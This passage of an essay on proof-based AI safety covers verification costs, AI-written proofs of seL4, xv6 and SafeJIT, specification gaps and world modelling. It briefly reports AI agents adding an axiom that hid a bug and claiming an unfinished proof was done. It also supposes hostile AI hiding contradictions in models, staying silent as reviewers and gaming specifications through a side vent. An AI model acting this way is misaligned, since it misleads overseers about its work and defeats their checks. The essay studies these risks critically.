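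The share of work that can be checked this way is probably well under half. Teaching, nursing, management, sales and most legal work consist largely of dealing with individual people, and in many other jobs the hard part is deciding what the requirements should be. The remaining work includes a good deal of software, chip design, logistics and industrial control. Requiring a single correct answer would reduce the share further, since most programs and designs have correct alternatives.

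Verifying a small share of AI's work may be enough for someone who sees proofs as one method among several. Electricity and water are a modest part of the economy, but nearly everything else stops without them, so verified control systems for them would be valuable even if all of AI's other work went unverified.

Checking proposals is not enough for anyone who thinks proof is the only safe path, because people must then do any work that can't be checked this way themselves or give it to weaker AI. One supporter has more or less accepted this, saying that general-purpose chatbots at the most dangerous levels of capability should wait until researchers know how to give an AI good values, and that the economy could grow enormously without them. But companies would have strong reasons to sell such chatbots anyway, so this answer depends on regulation and international agreement. The commenter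 who asked about the share of valuable work said that if the proposal amounts to "don't build such AIs", its supporters should say so more directly.

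## Whether AI will make proofs cheap in time

A gatekeeper needs a supply of proofs, and until recently every large proof about software took specialists years. The research group Trustworthy Systems wrote a 200,000-line proof to verify 7,500 lines of C code in its seL4 kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, but the proof took about 20. Of these, 11 went into the proof itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries, so the developers thought verifying a similar kernel would take only about six. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost at about $350 per line, or roughly $3 million in all. At that price, proof-based safety would cover only a few small programs.

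### How the work grows

Larger systems take disproportionately more effort to verify. *QED at Large* (2020) surveys studies of the seL4 project that found that effort grows in proportion to the length of a proof, which in turn grows with the square of the length of the property it proves. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites the same pattern in other large verification projects.

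If the pattern held at every size, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need about 2,000 person-years. Splitting the system into ten modules and verifying each separately would reduce this to about 200, plus the work of showing that the modules fit together. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends small modules with simple specifications for this reason.

The work also continues after the proof is finished, because software changes. When the seL4 team gave the kernel a new way to handle replies to messages, verifying it again took about a person-year. People writing a long proof can't tell how close they are to the end. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* explains that a subtle flaw in one definition can force them to redo everything that depends on it.

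### From competition problems to small programs

Proponents expect AI to remove most of the effort of producing proofs. In early 2025 Ammann pointed to miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written in formal languages, on which AI's success rate had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Seed-Prover reached 99.6 per cent in August 2025.

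Proving theorems differs from proving things about programs, so Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Dougherty, collected 12,504 formal specifications, most of them for small programs. In "vericoding", an AI receives a specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The specifications are written in Dafny, Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the reasoning, and the AI mainly supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true after each pass through a loop. In Lean, the AI has to construct the proof itself. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

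In a talk published in November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI had succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier job of verifying an existing program, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He expected all these rates to improve a lot soon.

These scores are higher than any single model's, because a task counted as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Rust and 17.9 per cent in Lean. The 96 per cent from 2025 also combines several models, while the 68 per cent from 2024 is one model's score. The best of the 2025 models scored 89 per cent alone, so the single-model failure rate still fell from 32 to 11 per cent in little more than a year.

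Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often when their solutions were longer. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that AI had translated poorly from another language.

Results from 2026 are much better. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that solved up to 100 per cent of the tasks on two of five Lean benchmarks. The five include CLEVER and VERINA, on which the models of 2025 together solved 8 and 25 per cent of the tasks in Lean, though with only five attempts each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) counts 1,054 accepted proofs about Rust programs. The median proof has 104 lines, and the longest has 1,167 lines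 for a 55-line program.

But a set of short exercises leaves out much of what makes real software hard to verify. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says the benchmarks for one widely used proof assistant omit memory that several parts of a program can change and processes that run at the same time, though an operating system has both.

### Real software

In July 2026 one could still argue that AI proofs of real software would be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplied another AI system's reported average benchmark cost, $12.60 per problem, by the 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals in the seL4 proof. The total was $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or 30 to 60 per cent of what seL4 cost.

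Large proofs also strain computers. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes AI agents that proved parts of a compression library safe from memory errors, on a machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The agents couldn't easily split the biggest proofs, because the verification framework uses a single proof for each function.

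Two larger projects later that year suggest that the human labour needed for proofs has already fallen sharply. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. It runs on several processor cores at once and has a file system that must survive power cuts. The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The agents worked through details that people find extremely tedious, and the project uncovered 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel.

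In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) describes a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages. It contains a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often target these compilers because a mistake in one can give a malicious web page control of the computer's memory. AI agents wrote the engine, the proof and the report. Ebner sent them about 180 messages, 68 of which were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!"

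| | seL4 | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code verified | 7,500 | 6,657 | about 6,500 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 485,000 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 27 | 240 | 75 |
| Time | about 20 person-years | 102 days | 29 days |
| Main result | The kernel does what its specification says | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and certain commands produce only permitted output | The engine never crashes, whatever program it runs |

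Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent about 0.6 person-years. Per line of code, that is roughly a thirtieth of what seL4 took. The comparison is rough because the projects proved different things. SafeJIT may still calculate wrong answers, and the xv6 proof doesn't show that the kernel will ever respond to a command or that one process can't spy on another. Both projects also relied on experts using tools that didn't exist in 2009.

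Changing a program and its proof also takes less work than it used to. In November 2026, Ebner's agents took about a week to add automatic memory management and two optimisations to SafeJIT and extend the proof to cover them.

The price of having AI write programs with proofs varies widely. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI turned short specifications into three such programs: a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and a virtual machine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026, most of which went on making the programs faster. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost about $47. Its programs were also proved correct, but they were 300 to 400 times slower, and two of them couldn't finish the test workloads in a reasonable time.

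### Models and specifications

Dickson could accept all of this, because he thought modelling and specifying were the hardest work. He wrote that even an AI with human-level general abilities would only be equivalent to an expert, and that experts have already spent on the order of millions of hours on the relevant science without getting close to the models that safety proofs would need. He concluded that major help would come only from superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late.

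For software, the history of seL4 is a problem for this argument. Its developers wrote the kernel's abstract specification in about four months of one person's time, while the proof took 20 years of it. If proofs had been free, the two together would have cost about one sixtieth as much. (This exaggerates the saving, because the team made some 300 changes to the specification during the proof, about half of them to fix bugs.)

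AI can also write some formal models. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that produces formal models of existing software and automatically searches them for errors. It checked 48 software systems at a median of $57 and 3.7 hours each, whereas experts need months to write such models by hand. Such a search usually proves less than full verification, but *Specula* shows that AI can do some of the work that Dickson thought would remain.

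He was right, however, about where the difficulty would move. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at completing proofs but bad at inventing the concepts that keep proofs manageable. In the file system, the agents described every operation by its effect on individual disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled until the researchers made the agents reason about files and directories instead. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal, usually because the researchers hadn't yet understood the problem well enough to state it precisely. Changing specifications was the slowest part of the project.

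Software is also unusually easy to model, because people can run it and compare the results with the model. To check their model of the computer, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allowed every result they saw. Dickson's main example was the effect of a new virus on a human body, where each comparison might take years and most would be unethical to run.

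None of these results from 2025 and 2026 is about a system like that, so they do little to weaken his argument about the physical world. If modelling a chemical plant took 20 person-years and proving it safe took another 20, fully automating the proof would only halve the work.

His claim that human-level AI wouldn't help much is less convincing. Ten thousand copies of such an AI, running day and night, would work ten million hours in six weeks. That would help a great deal if the obstacle is a shortage of expert thinking, but not if the obstacle is the time it takes to grow cells and make measurements. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and look for cases that would surprise the people writing it, much as coding assistants already help programmers. She admits that people can reasonably disagree about how much this will help and how soon.

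The claim about superintelligence therefore fails for software, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, a commercial product, but it may still hold for the threats that worried Dickson most. Dougherty's plan depends on AI becoming vastly better than people at writing proofs before it becomes too dangerous for verified software to contain. The results of 2026 make that look more likely, but attackers can use the same AI. Ammann says that tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while proofs could end the contest for good. That is true of a program once somebody has verified it, but until then the defenders have to deal with every bug, because an attacker needs only one.

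### Trusting the prover but not the author

AI agents can't yet work on proofs without supervision, but many of their mistakes do no harm. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify one function in the file system, it modified the kernel and added a new axiom, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. One of Ebner's agents reported that it had proved a lemma when the proof still had a gap. A proof checker can expose both kinds of mistake by listing every axiom and gap a theorem depends on. People therefore don't need to trust the agent, as long as they read that list and the statement of the theorem.

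A checker can't protect them in the same way from the author of the model or the specification. Suppose an AI writes a model of the water tank in which the drain always removes at least half a unit per step. A gatekeeper that allows the level plus the inflow to reach 10.5 is safe in this model, and the AI can prove it. The proof is valid, but the real tank can overflow if the drain gets blocked. A hostile author could also hide two contradictory assumptions in a long model. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the AI could then prove that any gatekeeper was safe.

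The checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is right. That requires asking people what they wanted and observing how the drain behaves. In Tegmark's version of vericoding, the human writes the specification and AI does the rest. Ammann also doesn't want AI to take over modelling completely, because its mistakes or hidden aims could end up in the model. AI can therefore save only so much labour, since people have to understand any statement they rely on, even if an AI drafted it.

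A large proof contains thousands of specifications of individual functions, but people don't have to understand all of them. AI wrote most of the ones for xv6. If one is wrong, either the final theorem won't follow from it or the mistake doesn't matter. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore had to trust only the final theorem, the model of the computer and the proof checker.

Both bugs that Ebner describes finding during the SafeJIT proof had survived because of mistakes in the model, which an agent had written. The model assumed, for example, that the processor would always notice when the engine replaced old instructions with new ones, so the proof succeeded even though the engine didn't check for failures there. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to attack the safety claim, and it found both problems in minutes. Such reviews are quick and clearly worth having, but they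 provide evidence rather than proof, and a reviewer that wanted the engine to be insecure could have kept quiet about the bugs.

### Delays that cheaper proofs won't remove

Much of the world's infrastructure runs on old software that nobody designed for verification. The xv6 project is encouraging because the kernel's developers hadn't planned for a proof, yet Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. Ebner's agents had an easier task, since they wrote SafeJIT to be verified and could redesign it whenever the proof got difficult. A power company can't redesign its control software so freely while the power station is running.

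Old software often has no precise specification. Ammann suggests having AI infer one from the code and its tests. But if an old controller sometimes floods a tank, a specification inferred from its behaviour may allow flooding, and an engineer would have to notice the mistake. Tegmark's group has started work on newer software, the messaging app Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app.

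Hardware is slower to replace than software. Suppose DNA synthesisers last ten years, their owners replace them at a steady rate, and a new law requires every new machine to have a gatekeeper. Three years later, about 70 per cent of the machines in use would still lack one. A faster way to write proofs wouldn't change this. Governments could order owners to scrap the old machines, but somebody would have to pay for it.

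Organisations also have to want verified systems. A verified kernel has existed since 2009, but nearly all computers still run unverified ones. Performance is one reason for resistance. People at special risk of attack can already protect themselves by switching off their browser's just-in-time compiler, but this makes heavy computations 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse, and most users leave it on. A verified compiler could remove the need to choose between security and speed, but SafeJIT isn't ready to replace the compilers in real browsers. It lacks exceptions, regular expressions, most of JavaScript's standard library, and the advanced optimisations in which most of the bugs in commercial compilers occur. Ebner thinks adding the missing language features would take more of the same kind of work, but verifying the optimisations would take considerably more effort.

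## Whether a specification can capture human values

Proofs that are easy to produce are useful only if they prove the right thing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the proving. Critics doubt that anyone can write specifications good enough to deserve this trust. They raise at least three different problems, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others.

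### Values, harm and missing cases

One objection is that human values are too complicated to write down and that people disagree about them. Dalrymple and colleagues put a specification of everything people might want at the top of their scale, and nobody claims to know how to write one. Learning values from behaviour is also difficult, because different values can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or may be afraid of lifts. As long as she can climb stairs, both explanations fit everything she does, so more observations won't show which is right. But if she breaks a leg, whether to put her in a lift depends on the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that most kinds of data leave ambiguities like this, even in unlimited amounts.

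Another objection is that, even if everyone had the same values, "harm" has no definition precise enough to check in open domains such as conversation. Dickson's example is misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. Suppose someone photographs empty supermarket shelves during a snowstorm and later posts the picture as evidence that a new law has caused shortages. A rule against doctored images would allow the post, while a rule against any image that could mislead somebody would block most photographs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

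A specification could rely on a neural network to interpret a word that is hard to define formally, such as "abusive". *Agents as Software* (2026) suggests specifying AI agents partly with conditions in natural language, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a level on their scale for logical rules that contain learned concepts. A proof could then show that an agent never sends a message that the network classifies as abusive, but it couldn't show that the network recognises abuse. An AI trying to get around the rule would look for abusive messages that the network fails to flag.

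Even when everyone agrees and every term is exact, a specification can leave something out. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An engineer might add that the output must have the same length as the input and contain the same values, but the output 1, 1, 3 would still pass for the input 3, 1, 3. The specification has to require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input. That works for numbers, but if the program sorts hospital patients by urgency, it may still put someone who has just arrived ahead of an equally urgent patient who has waited for hours.

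The objection that specifications miss cases applies most widely, because it affects water tanks and sorting programs as well as chatbots. It is also the easiest to fix case by case, because an engineer who notices a missing condition can usually add it in a line. Programmers know what to require of a sorting program because they have written them for decades. Nobody has comparable experience specifying an AI scientist, and people discussing Hatfield-Dodds's bet about an unpickable lock found that even "picking" needed a definition.

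### Wei Dai's objection

In the online discussion of a 2024 document by Goldhaber and Omohundro on provably safe AI, Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, asked whether Omohundro expected to formalise social systems and the properties people want them to have. Dai didn't think this could happen in time, because it would require a good account of human values, of what an agent is and of how agents should make decisions, and he thought philosophy was progressing too slowly on these questions. AI might speed it up, but he considered automating philosophy another hard problem, and an extremely neglected one.

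Dai also pointed out that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than human values. For example, a 1982 definition of secure encryption required that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents, but it assumed an attacker who only listens. Later definitions allowed for attackers who can also get the recipient to respond to messages the attackers made up. In 1998 a cryptographer showed that an attack of this kind worked against the protocol that protected web pages. This history supports Dai's point about how long definitions take, although encryption that met the 1982 definition was still far better than encryption that met none.

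Omohundro replied that AI-powered attacks on banking, voting and communications are coming soon, and that the defences need formal rules that hold up against stated classes of attack. He agreed that the philosophical questions matter in the longer term, but he thought people should build reliable ways of making such choices rather than try to answer every question now. He suggested formalising mechanisms such as quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. A proof could assure everyone that the software follows these rules.

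Dai answered that this was much less ambitious than making society safe from superhuman AI, and therefore more feasible, but that it did nothing about threats such as AI-created bioweapons. Omohundro said the ambition was low only at the start, because nobody can fully trust more advanced social contracts until the hardware and software that carry them out are secure.

Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Voters can approve a specification with a gap in it, and a proof that the software counted their votes correctly won't reveal the gap. The voting rule also depends on assumptions about the world, since anyone who registers twice can cast 20 votes on an issue where others can cast only ten. Omohundro's plan postpones the philosophical choices until people have better institutions for making them, which will help only if those institutions arrive before the most dangerous AI.

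### Forbidden states and goals

Ammann tries to avoid most of these choices instead of postponing them. She says a safety specification doesn't have to describe what people prefer. It can list the states that a system must never enter in a particular setting, and engineers can specify the system's task separately. Together, these form a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach its goal without ever entering a forbidden state, whatever its surroundings do within the limits of the model.

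Consider the first tank again, with an inflow of up to 3 per step and a drain that removes between 0 and 1. The forbidden set is every level above 10, and the goal is a level of at least 8. A verifier can work backwards from the goal:

1. From any permitted level of 6 or more, the controller can bring the level plus the inflow to between 9 and 10. The tank then ends the step at 8 or higher without passing 10.
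2. From a level between 4 and 6, an inflow of 3 brings the tank to at least 6.
3. In the same way, the controller can get from 2 to at least 4, and from an empty tank to at least 2.

An empty tank can therefore always reach the goal within four steps. Suppose someone raises the goal to 9.5. The level plus the inflow can't exceed 10, and the drain might remove a full unit, so no controller can guarantee a level above 9. A verifier can detect this conflict, but people have to decide whether to accept a lower level, build a taller tank or give up the guarantee.

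People have to decide what a specification forbids, and they can miss things. Filling a tank at full flow might cut the water pressure in a hospital on the same main, and the specification would permit this if nobody had thought to forbid it. The problem gets worse when a capable AI has a goal besides meeting the specification. If a factory's specification limits the smoke that a sensor measures in the chimney, an AI told to maximise output might send the smoke through a side vent. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins for harm tend to fail once something optimises against them. They want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. That helps with an AI whose only aim is to meet the specification, but the factory's AI has also been told to maximise output, so it still has a reason to use the side vent.

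People can reduce this risk by forbidding more, but then they lose things they want. Dalrymple and colleagues mention specifications under which an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. A medical AI that met such a specification would have no reason to persuade a patient to take a life-saving drug. Ammann admits that a rule against any DNA that could help a virus enter human cells would also block some gene therapies. A wide enough forbidden set removes the need to judge individual cases, but people still have to decide how many useful actions to give up.

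### Harm compared with doing nothing

Some dangers exist whatever an AI does. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying without treatment and a 3 per cent chance with it. A specification that limits the risk of death to 1 per cent would rule out both treating her and not treating her. Ammann suggests that a specification could instead limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. The verifier could then calculate the risk in the world model with and without the proposed action, and approve the action if it raises the risk by no more than a set margin. It would approve the treatment because the treatment lowers the risk.

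If a specification limits how much more harm an AI may cause than it would by doing nothing, somebody still has to define harm, set the limit and say what "doing nothing" means. For an AI that already runs a power grid, doing nothing could mean leaving the controls as they are or switching itself off. If it means switching off, and that would black out a city, almost any action looks safe by comparison. Small harms also add up over many actions, so the limit has to cover all the AI's actions together.

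The comparison can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose that ten of every hundred patients would die untreated, and that a drug saves all ten but kills three others who would have lived. The overall risk of death falls from 10 per cent to 3, so the drug passes. Some people would accept this trade and others would not, and the calculation doesn't settle which of them is right. The specification also doesn't require the AI to help anyone. An AI that could prevent a flood but does nothing still passes, because its actions are compared with doing nothing.

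With a margin of zero, the specification forbids many ordinary things. For example, it forbids opening a swimming pool, because a pool makes drowning more likely than an empty site does, even though most towns want a pool.

### Asking people about the cases that matter

Any of these specifications can have omissions, and AI may help people find them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes how this can work for software.

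A user might ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another could drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4, and only the user knows which is right. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, calls the task of translating such wishes into checkable statements "intent formalization", and thinks the main obstacle is finding out whether the statements are right.

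One approach is to ask the user about the cases most likely to reveal a misunderstanding. In TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, a language model writes several candidate programs, and the system looks for inputs for which the programs give different outputs. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, the system discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

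That is a large improvement from asking the user a few questions, although the study was small and used benchmark exercises. The method finds an omission only if the candidate programs disagree about it. If every candidate puts new patients ahead of equally urgent ones who arrived earlier, the system won't ask whether that order is right. The user must also know the answer, which is reasonable to expect for a list of numbers, but less so for two power grid plans that differ only in which district loses electricity first.

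Tests can reveal a weak specification before anybody writes the program. Someone takes an example with a known correct output, changes the output to a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri says this exposed a flaw in a two-line, AI-written specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was meant to define the shared elements of two lists. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list always passed. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), a benchmark called Verus-SpecGym also showed that running specifications on examples catches errors that AI judges miss. But somebody has to supply the examples and know the correct outputs.

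Intent formalisation works best when people have already described what they want in detail. Lahiri reports that AI agents in a system called 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, from which a verified tool generates the code. He admits that most of the evidence comes from small benchmark problems, and that it isn't clear what a specification should look like for something like a machine-learning pipeline.

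### How often AI writes the wrong specification

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java programs, nearly all written by language models, that a verifier had accepted. About 23 per cent had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true when the program finishes), so they required nothing of the program's result. In 657 cases the model had changed the body of the program it was supposed to describe. One specification, for a program that switches letters between upper and lower case, required a lower-case letter to become an upper-case letter but did not require it to be the same letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed.

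Only 35.6 per cent of the accepted specifications both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Newer models may do better, because many of the specifications came from older ones such as GPT-4o. The measure is rough, since its results matched the judgments of two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications. Still, AI agents wrote adequate specifications more often when they received the measure's results as feedback.

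A missing postcondition is at least easy to detect. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements*, looked for specifications that describe the wrong behaviour. They gave three language models a written requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. For each model, 903 of the programs did not meet the requirement, so a specification that matched the requirement should have made verification fail on them.

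Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, did so in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 24 to 25 per cent for the others. In about 7 per cent of attempts, the verifier accepted the faulty program, usually because the specification had copied the program's mistake rather than because it was simply too weak. Current AI can probably do better, because Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also gave no credit for about 500 specifications that their automatic method couldn't classify, some of which may have been correct.

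Hiding the program from the model would stop it from copying mistakes, but it also makes proofs harder to find. For correct programs, 23 per cent of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone passed verification, compared with 9 per cent of those they wrote from only the requirement and a description of the program's inputs and outputs. One task was to count the cells in a growing diamond shape. The specification that GPT-5.5 wrote from the code repeated the program's formula, so the proof was easy but showed only that the program follows its own formula. De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979 that a program and its specification must come from independent sources, and this applies to AI as well.

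*AfterVibe* counts a specification as correct if AI can use it to regenerate code that works the same way as the original. This is a sensible test of whether a specification describes existing software accurately, but a specification that reproduces a bug in the software also passes.

### Whose tolerance for risk

A specification may match its author's intent exactly and still impose the author's choices on everyone else. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk a specification allows. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of research on this and related social questions. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy. One result is *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026), which treats collective consent as a problem in social choice, the study of how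 to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

Ammann wants people with different interests to deliberate about acceptable risks, and researchers to find bargaining solutions that can combine their preferences even when information about them is incomplete. Economists have several rules for this. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each gain is relative to what the party would get without an agreement. Suppose farmers want a reservoir kept full, while a town below it worries about floods:

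| Maximum level | Farmers' gain | Town's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Low | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Adding the gains favours the high level, while the Nash solution favours the medium one. If the town measured its gains on a scale ten times as large, the Nash solution would stay the same, but the sum would favour the low level. This is a good reason to prefer the Nash solution when nobody knows how to compare one group's gains with another's. But people still have to choose a rule, agree on what happens if there is no deal, and decide who takes part, and future residents of the town can't take part.

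Outsiders can at least read and dispute a written specification, which they can't do with rules hidden in a neural network. But if experts can overlook the empty list, most citizens will need help to find a loophole in a long formal document. Ammann's programme is funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Reviewers can find disputed choices this way, but somebody still has to settle them. If every group can add a prohibition and nobody can remove one, the specification may end up forbidding the reservoir.

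### Does every approach have this gap?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach. Ammann makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it isn't clear how they translate into the model's behaviour.

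Defenders of proof-based safety are right that no approach avoids the problem of capturing human values, but the consequences differ between approaches. If someone asks a language model to plan how to fill a water tank, it may leave enough water for a hospital without being told to, because it has learned from human writing that people care about hospitals. A gatekeeper that checks plans against a specification will always approve a plan that cuts off the hospital's water if the specification doesn't mention the hospital. But a clever user might talk the language model into ignoring the hospital, whereas a gatekeeper would still enforce a rule that protects it.

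Developers can train an AI to behave well and then put its proposals through a gatekeeper. In cases the specification omits, safety then depends on the training. Ammann, who wants a portfolio of methods, can accept this. It is a bigger problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, who don't trust training to make powerful AI safe. If the AI is hostile, it will look for the omitted cases, where the gatekeeper offers no protection.

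## Whether the physical and social world can be modelled well enough

A rule that protects a hospital's water supply works only if the world model can predict which actions would cut the supply off. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to model a water tank, but critics doubt that anybody can model a virus, a city or a conversation well enough. Making proofs easier to produce does little to answer this objection.

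### Missing rules and missing measurements

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical system needs rules that describe how the system behaves, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, Dickson adds, a prover would need the system's initial conditions (its exact state at the start), which nobody can measure for a human body.

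To show how far away this is, Dickson cites a 2022 simulation by researchers at the University of Illinois, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell. That cell has about 2 billion atoms and is much simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. On measurement, he cites a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which researchers at Google finished in 2024 after several years of work. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still have to correct it by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Self-driving cars are a much easier case, but Dickson says that even their world models are only rough approximations.

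Initial conditions matter most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so instruments that are a thousand times more precise extend forecasts by only ten days. This helps explain why Ammann leaves chaotic systems out of her proposal.

A complete simulation is rarely the best way to prove something. An engineer can show that a tank won't overflow without tracking its molecules. The basic physical rules are also largely known, though biologists lack a practical way to derive a cell's behaviour from them. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification could require the system to stay within those domains.

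Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and other colleagues had described more practical difficulties in 2022. One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically. Its designers don't know how many pedestrians and vehicles it will meet, let alone what they will do. The car detects its surroundings only through noisy sensors, which are themselves hard to model, and things nobody has thought to list may also affect it. A device driver, the software that operates a printer or a disk, is easier to verify because its surroundings can affect it only through a well-defined interface.

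### Ranges instead of predictions

The main reply is that a model can be useful without being exact. A sound overapproximation has to allow everything the real system can do, but it doesn't have to predict which of those things will happen. In Ammann's example, the model only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. The model can also start from a range of initial conditions, so nobody has to measure them exactly.

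Engineers can build a sound model by grouping states. Suppose a model records only whether a tank's level is low (below 4), middle (4 to 8) or high (above 8). If the valve is shut and the drain removes up to 1 unit, a middle level can stay in the middle or become low. A sound model has to allow both outcomes, so a model that assumed the level would stay in the middle would be unsound, even though it would usually be right.

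Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious idea is to prove that every such simplification is sound relative to the laws of physics. They admit that this would take an immense amount of computation, and suggest working in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such approximations as an open challenge.

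Modelling with ranges of possible values can be too cautious, because it treats rare events the same as common ones. A model can use probabilities instead, but they have to be right. A compromise is to use a set of probability distributions and require the system to be safe enough under all of them.

Suppose a tank can absorb one hour of heavy rain but overflows after two in a row. If heavy rain has a 1 per cent chance in each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of overflow in a given pair of hours is 0.01 per cent. If the engineer knows only that the hourly chance is between 1 and 5 per cent, the verifier has to use 5, which gives an upper limit of 0.25 per cent. But rain tends to last, so the hours are not independent. If one wet hour could raise the chance of another to as much as 60 per cent, the limit becomes 3 per cent. Each change makes the guarantee more trustworthy but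 raises the limit on the risk. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding theorists to find better ways to represent different sources of uncertainty in formal models.

Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. A model in which anything can happen is a sound model of the whole universe, but it is vacuous because nobody can use it to prove that anything is safe. Supporters need a model that covers everything that could really happen but still rules out enough to prove safety.

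### A tank in the rain

The tank shows how a model can be too broad. Suppose each step lasts an hour, in which rain adds between 0 and 2 units and the drain still removes between 0 and 1. This model includes the rain that the first one left out, but nobody can prove any controller safe in it, because an empty tank can overflow in the sixth hour even if the valve stays shut.

Now add an emergency drain that removes 2 units an hour when it is open, and give the gatekeeper two rules:

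- At a level x of 8 or below, allow an inflow u only if x + u + 2 is at most 10. Otherwise keep the valve shut.
- Above 8, keep the valve shut and open the emergency drain.

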